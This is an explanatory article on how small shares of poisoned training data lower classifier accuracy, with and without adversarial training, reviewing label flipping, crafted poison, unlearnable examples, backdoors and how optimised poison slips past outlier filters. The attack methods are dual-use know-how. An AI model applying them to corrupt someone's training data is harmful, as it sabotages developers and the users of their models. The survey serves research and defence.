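# How small shares of poisoned training data reduce model accuracy, with and without adversarial training

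## Poisoned training data and adversarial training: what the terms mean

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the examples from which a machine-learning model learns. The attacker alters only the training data, and the harm appears later, when people use the model on ordinary inputs. The risk exists because few developers make all their own data. They scrape it from the web, buy labels from crowdworkers or retrain on what users send in, and a stranger can plant material in any of these sources. The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces the first known attack to 2006, against software that wrote signatures for detecting computer worms. Two years later, an attack on a spam filter fed it spam padded with long runs of words from legitimate mail. After retraining, the filter threw out legitimate mail.

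In adversarial training, the training program replaces each example with the slightly altered version that the model handles worst. Its designers meant it to defend against a different attack, in which someone alters the inputs to a model that has already been trained. Researchers disagree about how well it protects against corrupted training data, and about whether poisoning a few percent of the examples does much harm to a large model in the first place.

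### How poison enters the training average

Take a classifier that sorts images into classes. Its developer has $n$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with a label $y_i$, and the classifier has a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters $\theta$. A loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$ scores each answer: close to zero when the model is confidently right, large when it is confidently wrong. Fitting the model means looking for the parameters with the lowest average loss:

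$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, x_i, y_i)$$

Textbooks call this empirical risk minimisation. In practice, a program takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient (how the loss on that batch changes with each parameter), and adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss. It repeats this over many passes through the data.

Nothing in this procedure checks where an example came from. Suppose an attacker adds $m$ examples of their own. The program now minimises

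$$(1-p)\cdot \text{(average clean loss)} \;+\; p \cdot \text{(average poison loss)}, \qquad p = \frac{m}{n+m}$$

so the poison share $p$ is exactly the weight of the poison in the average. It is tempting to conclude that 3 percent of the weight buys 3 percent of the damage, but that doesn't follow. At the parameters that suit the clean data best, the clean part of the average is flat, so the only push comes from the poison, and its strength is $p$ times the average gradient of the poison loss. An attacker can look for examples where that gradient is large. How far the parameters then travel depends on how steeply the clean loss rises as they leave their old position, and how many test inputs change class depends on how many sat close to a boundary. None of these quantities has to scale with $p$.

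A capable attacker therefore faces a two-level problem. They want the poison that makes the model as bad as possible on clean data, given that the developer will train it to minimise loss on the mixture of clean and poisoned data. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) treats this as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which a leader moves first, here by choosing the poison, and a follower responds, here by training. A pixel in a poisoned image affects test accuracy only through the retrained parameters, so the attacker needs to know how the whole fitted model would shift if that pixel changed. Exact formulas for this shift exist for simple models, but for neural networks there are only approximations, which are slow to compute. One older method took over 2,000 hours to poison a small digit-reading network when Lu and colleagues ran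 it on the full data set.

### Four ways to poison a training set

The simplest attack is the random label flip. For example, the attacker labels a picture of a handwritten 7 as a 1, without changing the picture. This requires no knowledge of the model. It lowers clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unaltered test inputs, though often not by much, and NIST warns that it may take a large percentage of flipped labels to degrade a model seriously. The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes work showing that random flips can do far less damage than the most harmful ones, and that finding the most harmful set is NP-hard, so in practice attackers settle for approximations.

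Attackers can also craft the examples they add to the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) trained a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest margin it can find, on 100 handwritten digits. They started with one mislabelled digit, such as a 7 marked as a 1, and changed its pixels in small steps that raised the loss on 500 held-out digits, refitting the classifier as they went. The lower stroke of the 7 gradually straightened until it looked rather like a 1. In their sample runs, adding this one example raised the error rate from 2–5 percent to 15–20 percent, well above the rate with the unaltered mislabelled digit. The attacker knew the learning algorithm and the training data, which Biggio and colleagues call a generally unrealistic assumption, though an attacker without the training data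 could substitute similar data.

Label flips and added crafted examples are both forms of indiscriminate poisoning, in which the attacker wants more errors of any kind across all clean test inputs. Crafted examples can have correct labels, as they did in the attack by Lu and colleagues. They trained a second network to produce the poisoned images in bulk, which was faster than optimising them one at a time.

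Perturbation poisoning changes the training inputs and keeps their labels correct. For example, a photographer who publishes her pictures but doesn't want anyone to train a model on them might add a faint pattern to each, invisible to people, before uploading it. In one version of the method, the patterns alone are enough to tell the classes apart, so a network trained on her pictures can learn the patterns as a shortcut and fail on clean pictures. Researchers call such data unlearnable examples. The attack can drastically lower accuracy on clean data. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (Yu and Sakuma, 2025) aims to remove a limitation of earlier methods, which assume that the attacker perturbs the entire training set and lose much of their effect once as little as 20 percent of it is clean.

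"Small" means two different things in this literature. In indiscriminate poisoning, the attacker poisons a small share of the training examples but can alter those examples without limit. Perturbation poisoning usually affects the whole data set, but each example changes only slightly, within a radius $r_p$. A large loss of accuracy after training on a fully perturbed data set is therefore no evidence about the effect of poisoning 3 percent of the data. The two kinds of poisoning are easy to confuse because NIST uses "availability poisoning" for anything that degrades a model's overall performance, while Yu and Sakuma reserve "availability attack" for perturbation poisoning and treat indiscriminate poisoning as a separate category.

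Unlike attacks meant to lower overall accuracy, backdoors barely change a model's accuracy on clean data. In BadNets, a 2017 attack that NIST counts as the first of its type, the attacker pastes a small patch onto some of the training images and changes their labels to a chosen class. The network learns to assign any image with the patch to that class, while it classifies images without the patch much as before. A developer who checks the model on clean data therefore sees nothing wrong. Targeted poisoning also leaves most results unchanged, causing errors on only a few chosen inputs. According to Yu and Sakuma, both kinds of attack usually require poisoning less than 10 percent of the data. Findings that a tiny amount of poison can plant a backdoor therefore don't show that the same amount would reduce clean accuracy.

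### Counting the poison

The poison share $p$ is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of all training examples. Many papers divide by the clean examples only, and usually write the result as $\varepsilon$. Converting is simple:

$$p = \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

Three poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones make $\varepsilon$ 3 percent, but $p$ is 3/103, or 2.9 percent. Lu and colleagues count poisoned examples relative to clean ones, so at $\varepsilon$ = 3 percent they add 1,260 poisoned images to their training set of 42,000 handwritten digits, for a total of 43,260. The difference between $\varepsilon$ and $p$ is trivial at this level compared with everything else that varies between experiments, but it grows with $\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon$ is 30 percent, $p$ is 23 percent, and when $\varepsilon$ is 100 percent, $p$ is 50 percent.

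An attacker who alters existing examples, by flipping labels or perturbing images, leaves the size of the data set unchanged, so altering three examples out of 100 poisons exactly 3 percent of the data. Only 97 clean examples then remain, whereas adding poison leaves all 100 in place. This loss rarely matters at a few percent, but at 80 percent the developer has both a large amount of poison and little clean data left.

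The symbol $\varepsilon$ is also confusing, because researchers on adversarial training use it for a radius rather than a share of the data. In their papers, an $\varepsilon$ of 8 means that each pixel may change by up to 8 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

Losses of accuracy, like shares of poisoned data, should be stated carefully, and percentage points are the least ambiguous choice. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) found that adding 3 percent poisoned data to a set of film reviews could raise a classifier's test error from 12 to 23 percent. That change can be described as a loss of 11 percentage points of accuracy, a near doubling of the error, or a fall of one eighth from the original accuracy.

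### Training on the worst nearby example

In the early 2010s, researchers found that a change too slight for a person to notice could change an image classifier's answer. They named the altered inputs adversarial examples. Researchers now report robust accuracy alongside clean accuracy, which some papers call standard or natural accuracy. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the worst possible change to each within a fixed radius. Leaving the input unchanged is also permitted, so robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy. Experimenters usually can't compute robust accuracy exactly for large networks, so they estimate it by running an attack and counting the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. If the attack is weak, the estimate will be too high.

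Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attack inside the training objective. Applied to a finite training set, with radius $r_t$, their objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le r_t} L(\theta, x_i + \delta_i, y_i)$$

This is the average loss from ordinary training, except that it replaces the loss on each example with the largest loss that any permitted change $\delta_i$ can produce. The label $y_i$ stays the same. Setting $r_t$ to zero recovers ordinary training.

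In their setup, each training step on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, starts with a batch of training images. The program shifts each image to a random point within the allowed radius, which is 8 brightness levels per pixel. Then, seven times, it computes how the loss would respond to each pixel, moves every pixel 2 levels in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any pixel that has left the radius. A pixel that started at brightness 100 can end anywhere from 92 to 108. If the random shift put it at 103 and making it brighter raises the loss, it moves to 105, then 107, then stops at 108 because 109 is outside the radius. The program then trains on the altered images as usual, computing the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters and taking one step that lowers the loss. The next time an image comes up, the search starts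 again against the updated model.

The seven-step search is called projected gradient descent (PGD), although here it increases the loss. A classical result, Danskin's theorem, guarantees that a parameter step computed at the worsened images also reduces the worst-case loss, but only under smoothness conditions that real networks don't meet. Mądry and colleagues rely instead on experiments, in which the adversarial loss fell steadily during training. Each parameter update needs eight gradient calculations, compared with one in ordinary training.

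The strength of the attack's search affects measured accuracy as well as training. The same trained network correctly classified 56.1 percent of CIFAR-10 test images against a one-step attack, 50.0 percent against seven steps of PGD, and 45.8 percent against twenty.

The theory of adversarial training assumes that examples are drawn from the true distribution, correctly labelled, and altered only at test time. If the training set contains poison, the objective still splits into a clean part with weight $1-p$ and a poisoned part with weight $p$, and adversarial training does not change those weights. For the 7 labelled as a 1, the inner search finds the nearby image that the model is least inclined to classify as a 1, and the outer step trains the model to classify that image as a 1 too. The procedure therefore enforces the wrong label across a whole neighbourhood of images. It has no step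 that corrects flipped labels, though experiments are needed to show whether it makes them more harmful in practice.

NIST classifies adversarial training as a defence against altered test inputs. For poisoning that degrades a whole model, it lists other remedies, such as removing suspicious examples before training, combining the votes of several models, or leaving the largest losses out of the average. Adversarial training might still help against poisoning because a poisoner's small change to a training image resembles an attacker's small change to a test image, and a model that has learned to ignore changes to test images might also ignore those in its training data.

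### The price in clean accuracy

Adversarial training usually makes a model less accurate on ordinary inputs. The large CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2 percent clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3 percent with adversarial training. Its robust accuracy rose from 3.5 to 45.8 percent, according to *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019). The drop in clean accuracy isn't limited to images. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), a film-review classifier fell from 89 to 81 percent clean accuracy when trained with a related method. That method minimises a provable upper limit on the worst-case loss, whereas PGD searches for a bad case.

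These figures are old, and researchers have long debated whether adversarial training must reduce clean accuracy. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) found that clean accuracy declined as the attack used in training grew stronger, and argued that the two goals may inherently conflict. However, *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) and *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) both found that on CIFAR-10 the accuracy gap between ordinary and adversarial training narrows as the training set grows, which suggests that it might vanish with unlimited examples. In the 2019 paper, the adversarially trained network classified 100 percent of its training images correctly, both clean and attacked, so it had enough capacity to fit both, and its errors came from how it generalised to new images. The film-review classifier, by contrast,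 classified only 86 percent of its own training data correctly, so the loss of accuracy probably has more than one cause. Whatever the cause, a developer with a fixed training set still faces the loss, and NIST was still describing it as usual in 2025.

Adversarial training can itself lower clean accuracy, which complicates any claim that it "removes" the damage from poison. Suppose (the figures are invented) that poison lowers an ordinarily trained model's clean accuracy from 95 to 89 percent, and an adversarially trained model's from 87 to 86. The damage has shrunk from 6 points to 1, but the poisoned ordinary model is still 3 points more accurate than the poisoned adversarially trained one. A developer who cared only about clean accuracy would do better with ordinary training, despite the poison. Real results can follow this pattern. The strongest attack that Lu and colleagues tried on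 CIFAR-10, at a share of 2.9 percent, lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by 5.5 points, while adversarial training lowered the accuracy of Mądry's network by 7.9 points with no poison at all. This comparison is rough because the networks and setups differ. An experiment on this question needs to measure accuracy under both ordinary and adversarial training, each with and without the poison.

### Shapes of a damage curve

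A damage curve plots the loss in clean accuracy against the poison share. The curve is straight if each additional percentage point of poison lowers accuracy by the same amount, flattens if each additional point lowers it by less than the one before, and steepens if each lowers it by more. It has a jump if accuracy stays roughly steady up to some share and then drops abruptly. The made-up figures below illustrate these shapes. Each row gives the total accuracy lost, in percentage points, at that poison share.

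| Shape | 1% | 2% | 3% | 4% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Flattening | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9.6 | 10 |
| Steepening | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 10 |
| Jump | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 9.7 | 10 |

Every curve below the first row is nonlinear, so the word "nonlinear" alone is nearly useless. On the flattening curve, the first percent of poison lowers accuracy by 6 points and the fifth percent lowers it by another 0.4. On the steepening curve, the first percent lowers accuracy by 0.4 points and the fifth by another 4.4. Someone who warns that poison acts nonlinearly might therefore mean that even a trace is dangerous, or that a trace is harmless and the damage starts at larger shares.

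The practical advice also depends on the curve's shape. Reducing the poisoned share of the data from 5 percent to 3 percent recovers 7.2 of the 10 lost accuracy points if the curve steepens, but only 1 point if it flattens. On a flattening curve, a developer has to remove nearly all the poison to recover much of the lost accuracy.

All four rows agree at 5 percent, so an experiment at that share alone can't distinguish them. Many poisoning experiments use a single share, often 3 percent. Scaling up from a low share can also mislead. Multiplying the loss at 1 percent by five gives 30 points on the flattening curve, three times the actual loss, and only 1.5 points on the curve with a jump. Distinguishing the curves requires testing several shares, with enough repeated runs to detect small differences. At 1 percent, the steepening and jump rows differ by a tenth of a point, or ten of CIFAR-10's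 10,000 test images.

Two properties of accuracy also affect the shape of the damage curve, whatever the attacker does. First, accuracy can't fall below zero, so every curve levels off eventually, and flattening is only informative if it starts while accuracy is still well above zero. Second, accuracy counts each answer as either right or wrong. A test image on which the model's confidence drops from 99 to 60 percent still counts as correct, although the loss on it has risen sharply. If many images are about equally far from a decision boundary, the average loss can rise from the first percent of poison onwards while accuracy stays the same, until a little more poison moves the whole group across the boundary. Accuracy then drops suddenly, even though the loss curve from the same experiment is smooth.

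## The case that a few percent of poisoned examples does large damage

Before calling damage disproportionate, it helps to know how much error a given amount of poison makes unavoidable. Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, worked this out for an idealised learner. They proved that if an attacker controls a share $p$ of the training examples, no learning method can guarantee an error rate below

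$$\frac{p}{1-p}$$

When 3 percent of the training data is poisoned, this bound is 3.1 percent. The bound equals the ratio of poisoned to clean examples, which many papers report as $\varepsilon$, so three poisoned examples per 100 clean ones give a bound of exactly 3 percent. An attack that adds about 3 points of error at that level does roughly the amount of damage that, by the theorem, nobody can rule out. An attack that adds 20 points does about seven times as much, which needs another explanation.

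### Two worlds that look the same

In Kearns and Li's setting, the learner must learn a yes-or-no rule, such as whether an email is spam, and is given the family of rules that contains the true one. It can request any number of examples of spam and of legitimate mail, and it has unlimited computation time. But each request goes to the attacker with probability $p$, and the attacker can return any example. The attacker knows the true rule and everything the learner has computed so far. The learner must succeed with high probability for any mix of emails.

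Kearns and Li's proof describes two worlds that the learner can't tell apart, illustrated here with an invented email example. Mail is easy to classify except for two rare kinds, lottery offers and mortgage offers. In world A, lottery offers are spam and mortgage offers are legitimate. In world B, it is the other way round. In both worlds, one rare kind makes up 3.1 percent of spam and the other makes up 3.1 percent of legitimate mail.

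Suppose $p$ is 3 percent and the learner requests 10,000 spam messages. About 9,700 of them are genuine, including 300 of the rare kind, and the attacker supplies the other 300. In world A the rare genuine messages are lottery offers and the attacker always supplies mortgage offers. In world B the two are swapped. In both worlds the learner receives 9,400 ordinary spam messages, 300 lottery offers and 300 mortgage offers. When the learner requests legitimate mail, the attacker supplies lottery offers in world A and mortgage offers in world B.

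The data are identical in both worlds, so a larger sample doesn't help the learner tell them apart. Any filter the learner chooses must misclassify a rare kind of mail in at least one of the worlds, and in that world it gets 3.1 percent of the spam or of the legitimate mail wrong. The argument requires a family of rules that contains both the world A rule and the world B rule, and every family that Kearns and Li studied met this requirement.

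Mahloujifar and colleagues (2018) point out that the impossibility proof also relies on "pathological" distributions of examples, chosen so that the attack works. Real mail may contain no pair of rare kinds of message that an attacker can swap this way, and a learner may do much better than the bound on a particular data set. The bound limits what a developer can guarantee in advance, but it doesn't predict the actual result.

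Kearns and Li also give an upper limit on the damage. If the learner has enough examples and finds a rule that disagrees with nearly as few of them as possible, the rule's error will, with high probability, stay below any chosen level that is more than four times the poison share. For 3 percent poison, this means an error rate of just over 12 percent at worst. The result assumes that a perfect rule exists, and finding a rule that fits the training data this well may take impractically long. If an experiment with 3 percent poison adds far more than 12 points of error, the excess probably comes partly from the learning algorithm and not only from the data.

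Learners can tolerate far more random error than deliberate error. Kearns and Li cite earlier work showing that, for some families of rules, an efficient learner can tolerate any rate of random labelling error below one half. In this kind of error, the example is genuine and only its label is wrong. Random errors do not consistently favour one wrong rule, so their effect shrinks as the sample grows, whereas the effect of the attacker's errors in the two-worlds proof does not.

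### Why crafted examples outweigh their number

Training settles where the pulls of all the examples on the model's parameters balance. Each example pulls in the direction that would reduce its own loss, and the strength of the pull is the size of its gradient. With $m$ poisoned examples and $n$ clean ones, and leaving aside any extra penalty that the developer adds to the loss, the balance is

$$\text{(average clean gradient)} \;+\; \frac{m}{n}\cdot\text{(average poison gradient)} \;=\; 0$$

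*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) uses this condition to check whether a given amount of poison can hold a model at a given set of bad parameters. With three poisoned examples per 100 clean ones, the average poison gradient has to be about 33 times as large as the average clean gradient. An attacker may still be able to meet this requirement, because the clean gradients mostly cancel one another out, so their average can be small even when each one is large.

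In an invented example, a model is at a bad setting where 100 clean examples each pull with strength 1, 55 towards a better setting and 45 away from it. The net clean pull is only 10, so three poisoned examples that each pull in the opposite direction with strength 3.4 can hold the model where it is. The poisoned examples don't need to be extraordinarily strong, because they all pull the same way while most of the clean pull cancels out.

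The damage from poisoned examples grows with the number of features that describe each example. Suppose the data have 5,000 features, each with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A typical example then lies about 71 units from the centre, because the distance grows with the square root of the number of features. The clean examples lie in all directions, so their average stays near zero. If an attacker adds three examples for every 100 clean ones, also 71 units from the centre but all in the same direction, the average moves about two standard deviations that way, even though each poisoned example is no further out than a typical clean one. Koh and colleagues link their finding that a small share of poison can often do a lot of harm to theoretical work on estimation with outliers, where the error of many traditional robust methods also grows with the square root of the number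 of features.

Practical training methods also let each example influence the model more than the ideal learner would. A learner that counts mistakes counts a misclassified example once, however far it lies on the wrong side of the decision boundary. A support vector machine uses a loss that keeps rising with that distance. When Biggio and colleagues attacked a linear support vector machine, the loss they could cause by moving a single added point had no upper limit, so they had to restrict how far the point could go.

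The attacker's two-level problem can be written as a formula. With $D_c$ for the clean data, $D_p$ for the poison, $D_{test}$ for the test data and $L(\theta; D)$ for the average loss on a data set $D$, the attacker looks for

$$\max_{D_p}\; L(\hat\theta;\, D_{test}) \quad\text{where}\quad \hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta L(\theta;\, D_c \cup D_p)$$

subject to a limit on the number of examples in $D_p$. The part on the right is the developer's ordinary training. Because accuracy moves in steps, attackers use a smooth loss in its place, and those who can't see the test data use other data like it.

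Nobody can solve this problem exactly at a useful scale, so every published attack is an approximation, and a better one may do more damage. Koh and colleagues added 30 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones to a data set of handwritten 1s and 7s. One version of their attack raised the test error by 1.1 points, and a refined version raised it by 7.5. They report that Steinhardt and colleagues had raised it by 39 points in 2017, with a method built for larger amounts of poison. A weak result may therefore mean that the model is robust or just that the attack was poor. However, most of these experiments give the attacker far more information than a real one would have, which biases the results toward overstating the damage.

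### Experiments on simple classifiers, 2012 to 2018

The early experiments used classifiers that separate classes with a single flat boundary. Although these classifiers are outdated, the experiments remain the clearest demonstrations that a small share of poisoned data can do large damage, because the training problem has one best solution and the attacker can predict it.

The single crafted digit that Biggio and colleagues added to 100 clean ones raised the error by at least 10 points, or ten times the Kearns–Li bound of 1 percent. A follow-up, *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), weakens this result. The 10-point increase came from running the attack five times from different starting points and keeping the best result. Without the restarts, the attacker needed at least 4–6 percent of the training data to reach the same error, which is roughly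 two to four times the corresponding bound. The training sets also had far fewer examples than features, since each digit has 784 pixels, and Biggio and colleagues reported high variance between runs.

Reporting damage to a single class can also make an attack look more powerful than it is. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) reports that less than 4 percent poison raised the error on the digit 8 from about 20 to 50 percent. If the ten digits are equally common, that adds about 3 points to the overall error, which is within the bound. The paper also reports an attack on all classes together, in which less than 6 percent poison nearly doubled the error of a logistic regression classifier.

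In 2017, Steinhardt and colleagues studied larger data sets, including the film reviews. For a given data set and outlier filter, they computed an upper limit on the loss that any attacker could cause. According to Koh and colleagues, the limit was low enough to show that the filter protected the classifier of 1s and 7s and another that separated pictures of dogs and fish, but it was too high to show this for the film reviews or for emails from the energy company Enron.

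Koh and colleagues then attacked the two unprotected data sets with three poisoned examples per 100 clean ones. The spam filter trained on 4,137 Enron emails, and about 124 poisoned ones raised its error from 3 to 24 percent. The review classifier trained on 25,000 reviews, and about 750 poisoned ones raised its error from 12 to 29 percent. One of their attacks did less harm on the full set of ten handwritten digits. The last column of the table below divides the added error by the Kearns–Li bound, which equals the number of poisoned examples per 100 clean ones.

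| Data and year | Poison per 100 clean | Error before | Error after | Added error ÷ bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of digits, best of five starts, 2012 | 1 | 2–5% | 15–20% | 10–18 |
| Pairs of digits, single start, 2014 | 4–6 | 2–5% | 15–20% | about 2–4 |
| Film reviews, 2017 | 3 | 12% | 23% | 3.7 |
| Enron spam, 2018 | 3 | 2.9% | 23.7% | 6.9 |
| Film reviews, 2018 | 3 | 11.9% | 29% | 5.7 |
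| Ten digits, 2018 | 3 | 7.5% | 13.7% | 2.1 |

Every row is above 1, and the 2018 Enron and film-review results also exceed the 12 points that an ideal learner could lose at this level of poison. So these classifiers lose more accuracy than the poison share alone makes unavoidable. The comparison is loose, though, because the 12-point bound assumes that a perfect rule exists, and no flat boundary separates film reviews perfectly.

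The variation across data sets matters as much as the largest figure. The 2018 attacks were less effective on the 1s and 7s and on the dogs and fish than on the text data, as the earlier guarantees implied. Koh and colleagues suspect that the text data are easier to attack because they have more features and no clean separation between the classes, but they call the question open. The film reviews have 89,527 features and the digits only 784, which fits the square-root argument, though a handful of data sets is too few to prove it.

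### Can a filter remove the poison?

Examples that pull so hard ought to look odd, and a developer could simply throw odd-looking examples away before training. This is a reasonable objection, and against older attacks it was correct. Koh and colleagues tried five kinds of filter, which discarded examples that were

- far from the average of their class,
- far out along the line between the two class averages,
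- badly fitted by a model trained on everything,
- out of keeping with the main patterns of variation in the data, or
- far from their nearest neighbours.

Each filter removed the most suspicious 5 percent of each class. The poisoned examples made up a smaller share than that, so a perfect filter would have removed them all. In tests, the filters defeated all the existing attacks.

The attackers in those tests, however, had not tried to hide the poisoned examples. Koh and colleagues added the filters to the attacker's optimisation problem, as limits on which poisoned examples were allowed, and the resulting poison got through. The error rates of 24 percent on spam and 29 percent on film reviews were measured after filtering. The researchers tested each filter separately and reported the error under the most effective one. Without one of the attacker's precautions against filtering, an attack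 on the spam classifier caused only 10 percent error instead of 23.7 percent.

Filters of this sort fail because they check examples one at a time, while the damage comes from the examples' combined effect. In the illustration with 5,000 features, all the poisoned examples lie at an ordinary distance from the centre, so a filter that checks distance would not reject them. Koh and colleagues doubt that better outlier detectors would solve the problem. They argue that for many natural distributions, even a perfect model of clean data can't stop an attacker from shifting the averages substantially.

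Strengthening another standard precaution, a penalty that keeps a model's parameters small, generally increased the damage from poison that had to pass only the distance filter. The penalty limits how much any one example can change the model, but a heavily penalised model can't fit the poison and the clean data at once, so it fits the clean data less well. A stronger penalty could still help the filter that discards badly fitted examples. These results also suggest that the attacks don't work by making the model overfit, since the penalty would then have reduced the harm.

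All these results relied on generous assumptions about the attacker, who knew the clean training data, the test data and the developer's training procedure, and fixed the poison before training began. Koh and colleagues relaxed some of these assumptions on the Enron data. When the attacker didn't know the test data, the error after the strongest attack fell from 23.7 to 19.0 percent, but the added error was still more than five times the bound. The error after the weakest of their three attacks fell from 18.3 to 10.9 percent.

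A wrong guess about the developer's training method weakened the attacks more. If the developer stopped after a single pass through the data, or used a different loss function from the one the attacker expected, the attacks still got past four of the filters, but the filter that discards badly fitted examples now prevented much of the damage. An attacker who knows less can compensate with a more cautious, somewhat weaker attack, and a developer can add filters that the attacker didn't plan for. Koh and colleagues expected that more sophisticated filters could beat their attacks, and that new attacks might then beat those filters.

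Computing time does little to limit these attacks. The fastest of the three took 27 seconds on two processor cores to raise the spam filter's error to 17 percent, while the slowest took nearly five hours.

### Claims about neural networks

These results don't automatically carry over to neural networks. Training a network can end at many different points, and Koh and colleagues warned that poison that works for one random starting point might fail for another. The attack by Lu and colleagues that lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by 5.5 points added less than twice the bound, and Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) later still considered existing attacks relatively ineffective against modern architectures. Two more recent experiments report much larger losses.

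*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi, 2025) describes an attack that reduced a network to random guessing with 1 percent poisoned data. The attack builds on work in distributed training, where many computers each send a gradient to a central program that averages them. Researchers already knew that one malicious participant could ruin the training by sending arbitrary gradients. A participant who can send only images has less freedom. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 adjustable values, while the small convolutional network in the experiment has 1.6 million parameters, so most gradients don't correspond to any image. Bouaziz and colleagues asked whether valid images could produce gradients close enough to a harmful one to do the same damage.

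With plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic training method in which each step is proportional to the gradient, three of four runs with 1 percent poison diverged, meaning that the parameters reached useless values. Random guessing gets 10 percent of CIFAR-10 right, so the loss of accuracy in those runs was dozens of times the bound.

The attacker in this experiment reads the network's current parameters at every training step and makes new poisoned images to suit them. They also know the update rule and have a separate stock of data like the training data, though they can't see the clean images in the current batch. The 1 percent is therefore a share of each batch, not a fixed share of a stored data set. Someone who plants images on a website for a scraper to collect doesn't have this access. Bouaziz and colleagues describe the set-up as a worst case and say that it is impractical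 for now. It makes sense for their purpose, which was to compare poisoned data with malicious gradients on equal terms.

The result also depends heavily on the training method. The researchers repeated the attack against Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent that rescales each step so that one huge gradient can't move the parameters far. The network's best validation accuracy, measured on held-out data during training, was 67.1 percent without poison and between 66.3 and 66.4 percent with 1 percent poison, a loss of less than a point and slightly below the bound. Even at 20 percent poison it lost only about 5 to 6 points, although it took 17 to 34 passes through the data to reach its best accuracy, compared with 4 for the clean network. Attackers who could send gradients directly still ruined the Adam-trained network at 1 percent, so having to work through images does weaken the attack.

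The poisoned images also did less harm when they had to stay close to real photographs, and a developer who kept the best version of the network from earlier in training avoided part of the loss in accuracy. A small vision transformer, a newer kind of image network, was less vulnerable and was harmed only at higher shares of poison. The safest conclusion is that a small share of valid images can destroy a neural network's accuracy when an attacker steers it at every training step and the training method does not limit large gradients. These results are weak evidence about ordinary scraped data sets.

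*Let the Neurons Die* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller loss of accuracy under conditions closer to ordinary poisoning. The attack targets a known weakness of rectified linear units, the components from which many networks are built. Such a unit passes on positive inputs and outputs zero for negative ones. If its input is negative for every training example, its output and gradient are always zero, and training can no longer adjust the unit, now called a dead neuron, through its own output. The attackers put their own network into a state where many units are likely to be dead, then made synthetic images whose gradients resemble the updates at that state.

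They added 200 of these images, all labelled as the same digit, to the 60,000 training images of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, so $p$ was about 0.33 percent. They repeated the experiment for each of the ten digits and with two versions of the attack. In most cases the network was 86–88 percent accurate after five passes through the data, compared with about 96 percent for clean training. This loss of 8 to 10 points is 24 to 30 times the bound, a larger multiple than any in the table above.

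The attacker knows the network's design, the loss function and the training data, but doesn't interfere with the training run. They finalize the poison before training, the developer starts from fresh random parameters, and the program shuffles the poisoned images in with the rest. Li and colleagues suggest that a compromised training service or an insider would have this kind of access. This attacker is much weaker than the one who rewrites the poison at every step, which makes the size of the loss more surprising.

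This evidence is limited because Li and colleagues ran each condition only once, on one small network, with the same random seed. They also trained for only five passes, and some of the networks were already recovering by then. With one version of the attack, images labelled as 9 had almost no effect. With the other, images labelled as 6 kept accuracy at 86–87 percent for four passes, but it rose to 94–95 percent on the fifth. Oddly, ten times as much poison did less lasting damage. When Li and colleagues added 2,000 images, 200 for each digit, both versions of the attack reduced accuracy at first, but the network finished close to the accuracy it reached on clean data.

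The network may be temporarily failing to recognise one digit. Each digit makes up about a tenth of the test images, so this would lower accuracy by about 10 points, and accuracy would recover quickly once the network learned that digit. This would fit both the size of the deficit and the sudden recoveries, but Li and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so it is a guess. Measuring accuracy for each digit and training for longer with several random seeds would show whether 200 images can do lasting harm or only delay learning by a few passes.

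## The case that large networks and robust learners withstand small shares

Every large loss described so far involved a linear classifier, a training set of 100 digits, an attacker who made fresh poison at each training step, or a training run that stopped after five passes. A sceptic can argue that these conditions caused most of the damage. When a neural network finishes training on a full data set with poison fixed in advance, the best published attacks lower its accuracy by between one and six percentage points at three poisoned examples per 100 clean ones.

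### The same test for every attack

By 2022, researchers had tested their attacks under conditions too different for the results to be comparable. Some gave the attacker the test data, and some trained on only 1,000 images. Lu and colleagues used one set of conditions, in which the attacker knows the training data, the network's design and the training procedure, but not the test images. The attacker adds poison to the full training set of 42,000 MNIST digits or 35,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. The developer then trains a fresh network on the mixture for 100 passes, with the same settings as for clean data. The table shows the loss in clean accuracy, in percentage points, at a poison share of 2.9 percent.

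| Data and model | Clean accuracy | Flipped labels | Best older attack | Lu and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.35% | 1.52 | 2.79 | 2.79 |
| MNIST, three-layer network | 98.04% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 1.50 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.13% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 1.11 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 69.44% | 0.45 | 1.13 | 4.29 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.95% | 0.16 | 2.05 | 5.54 |

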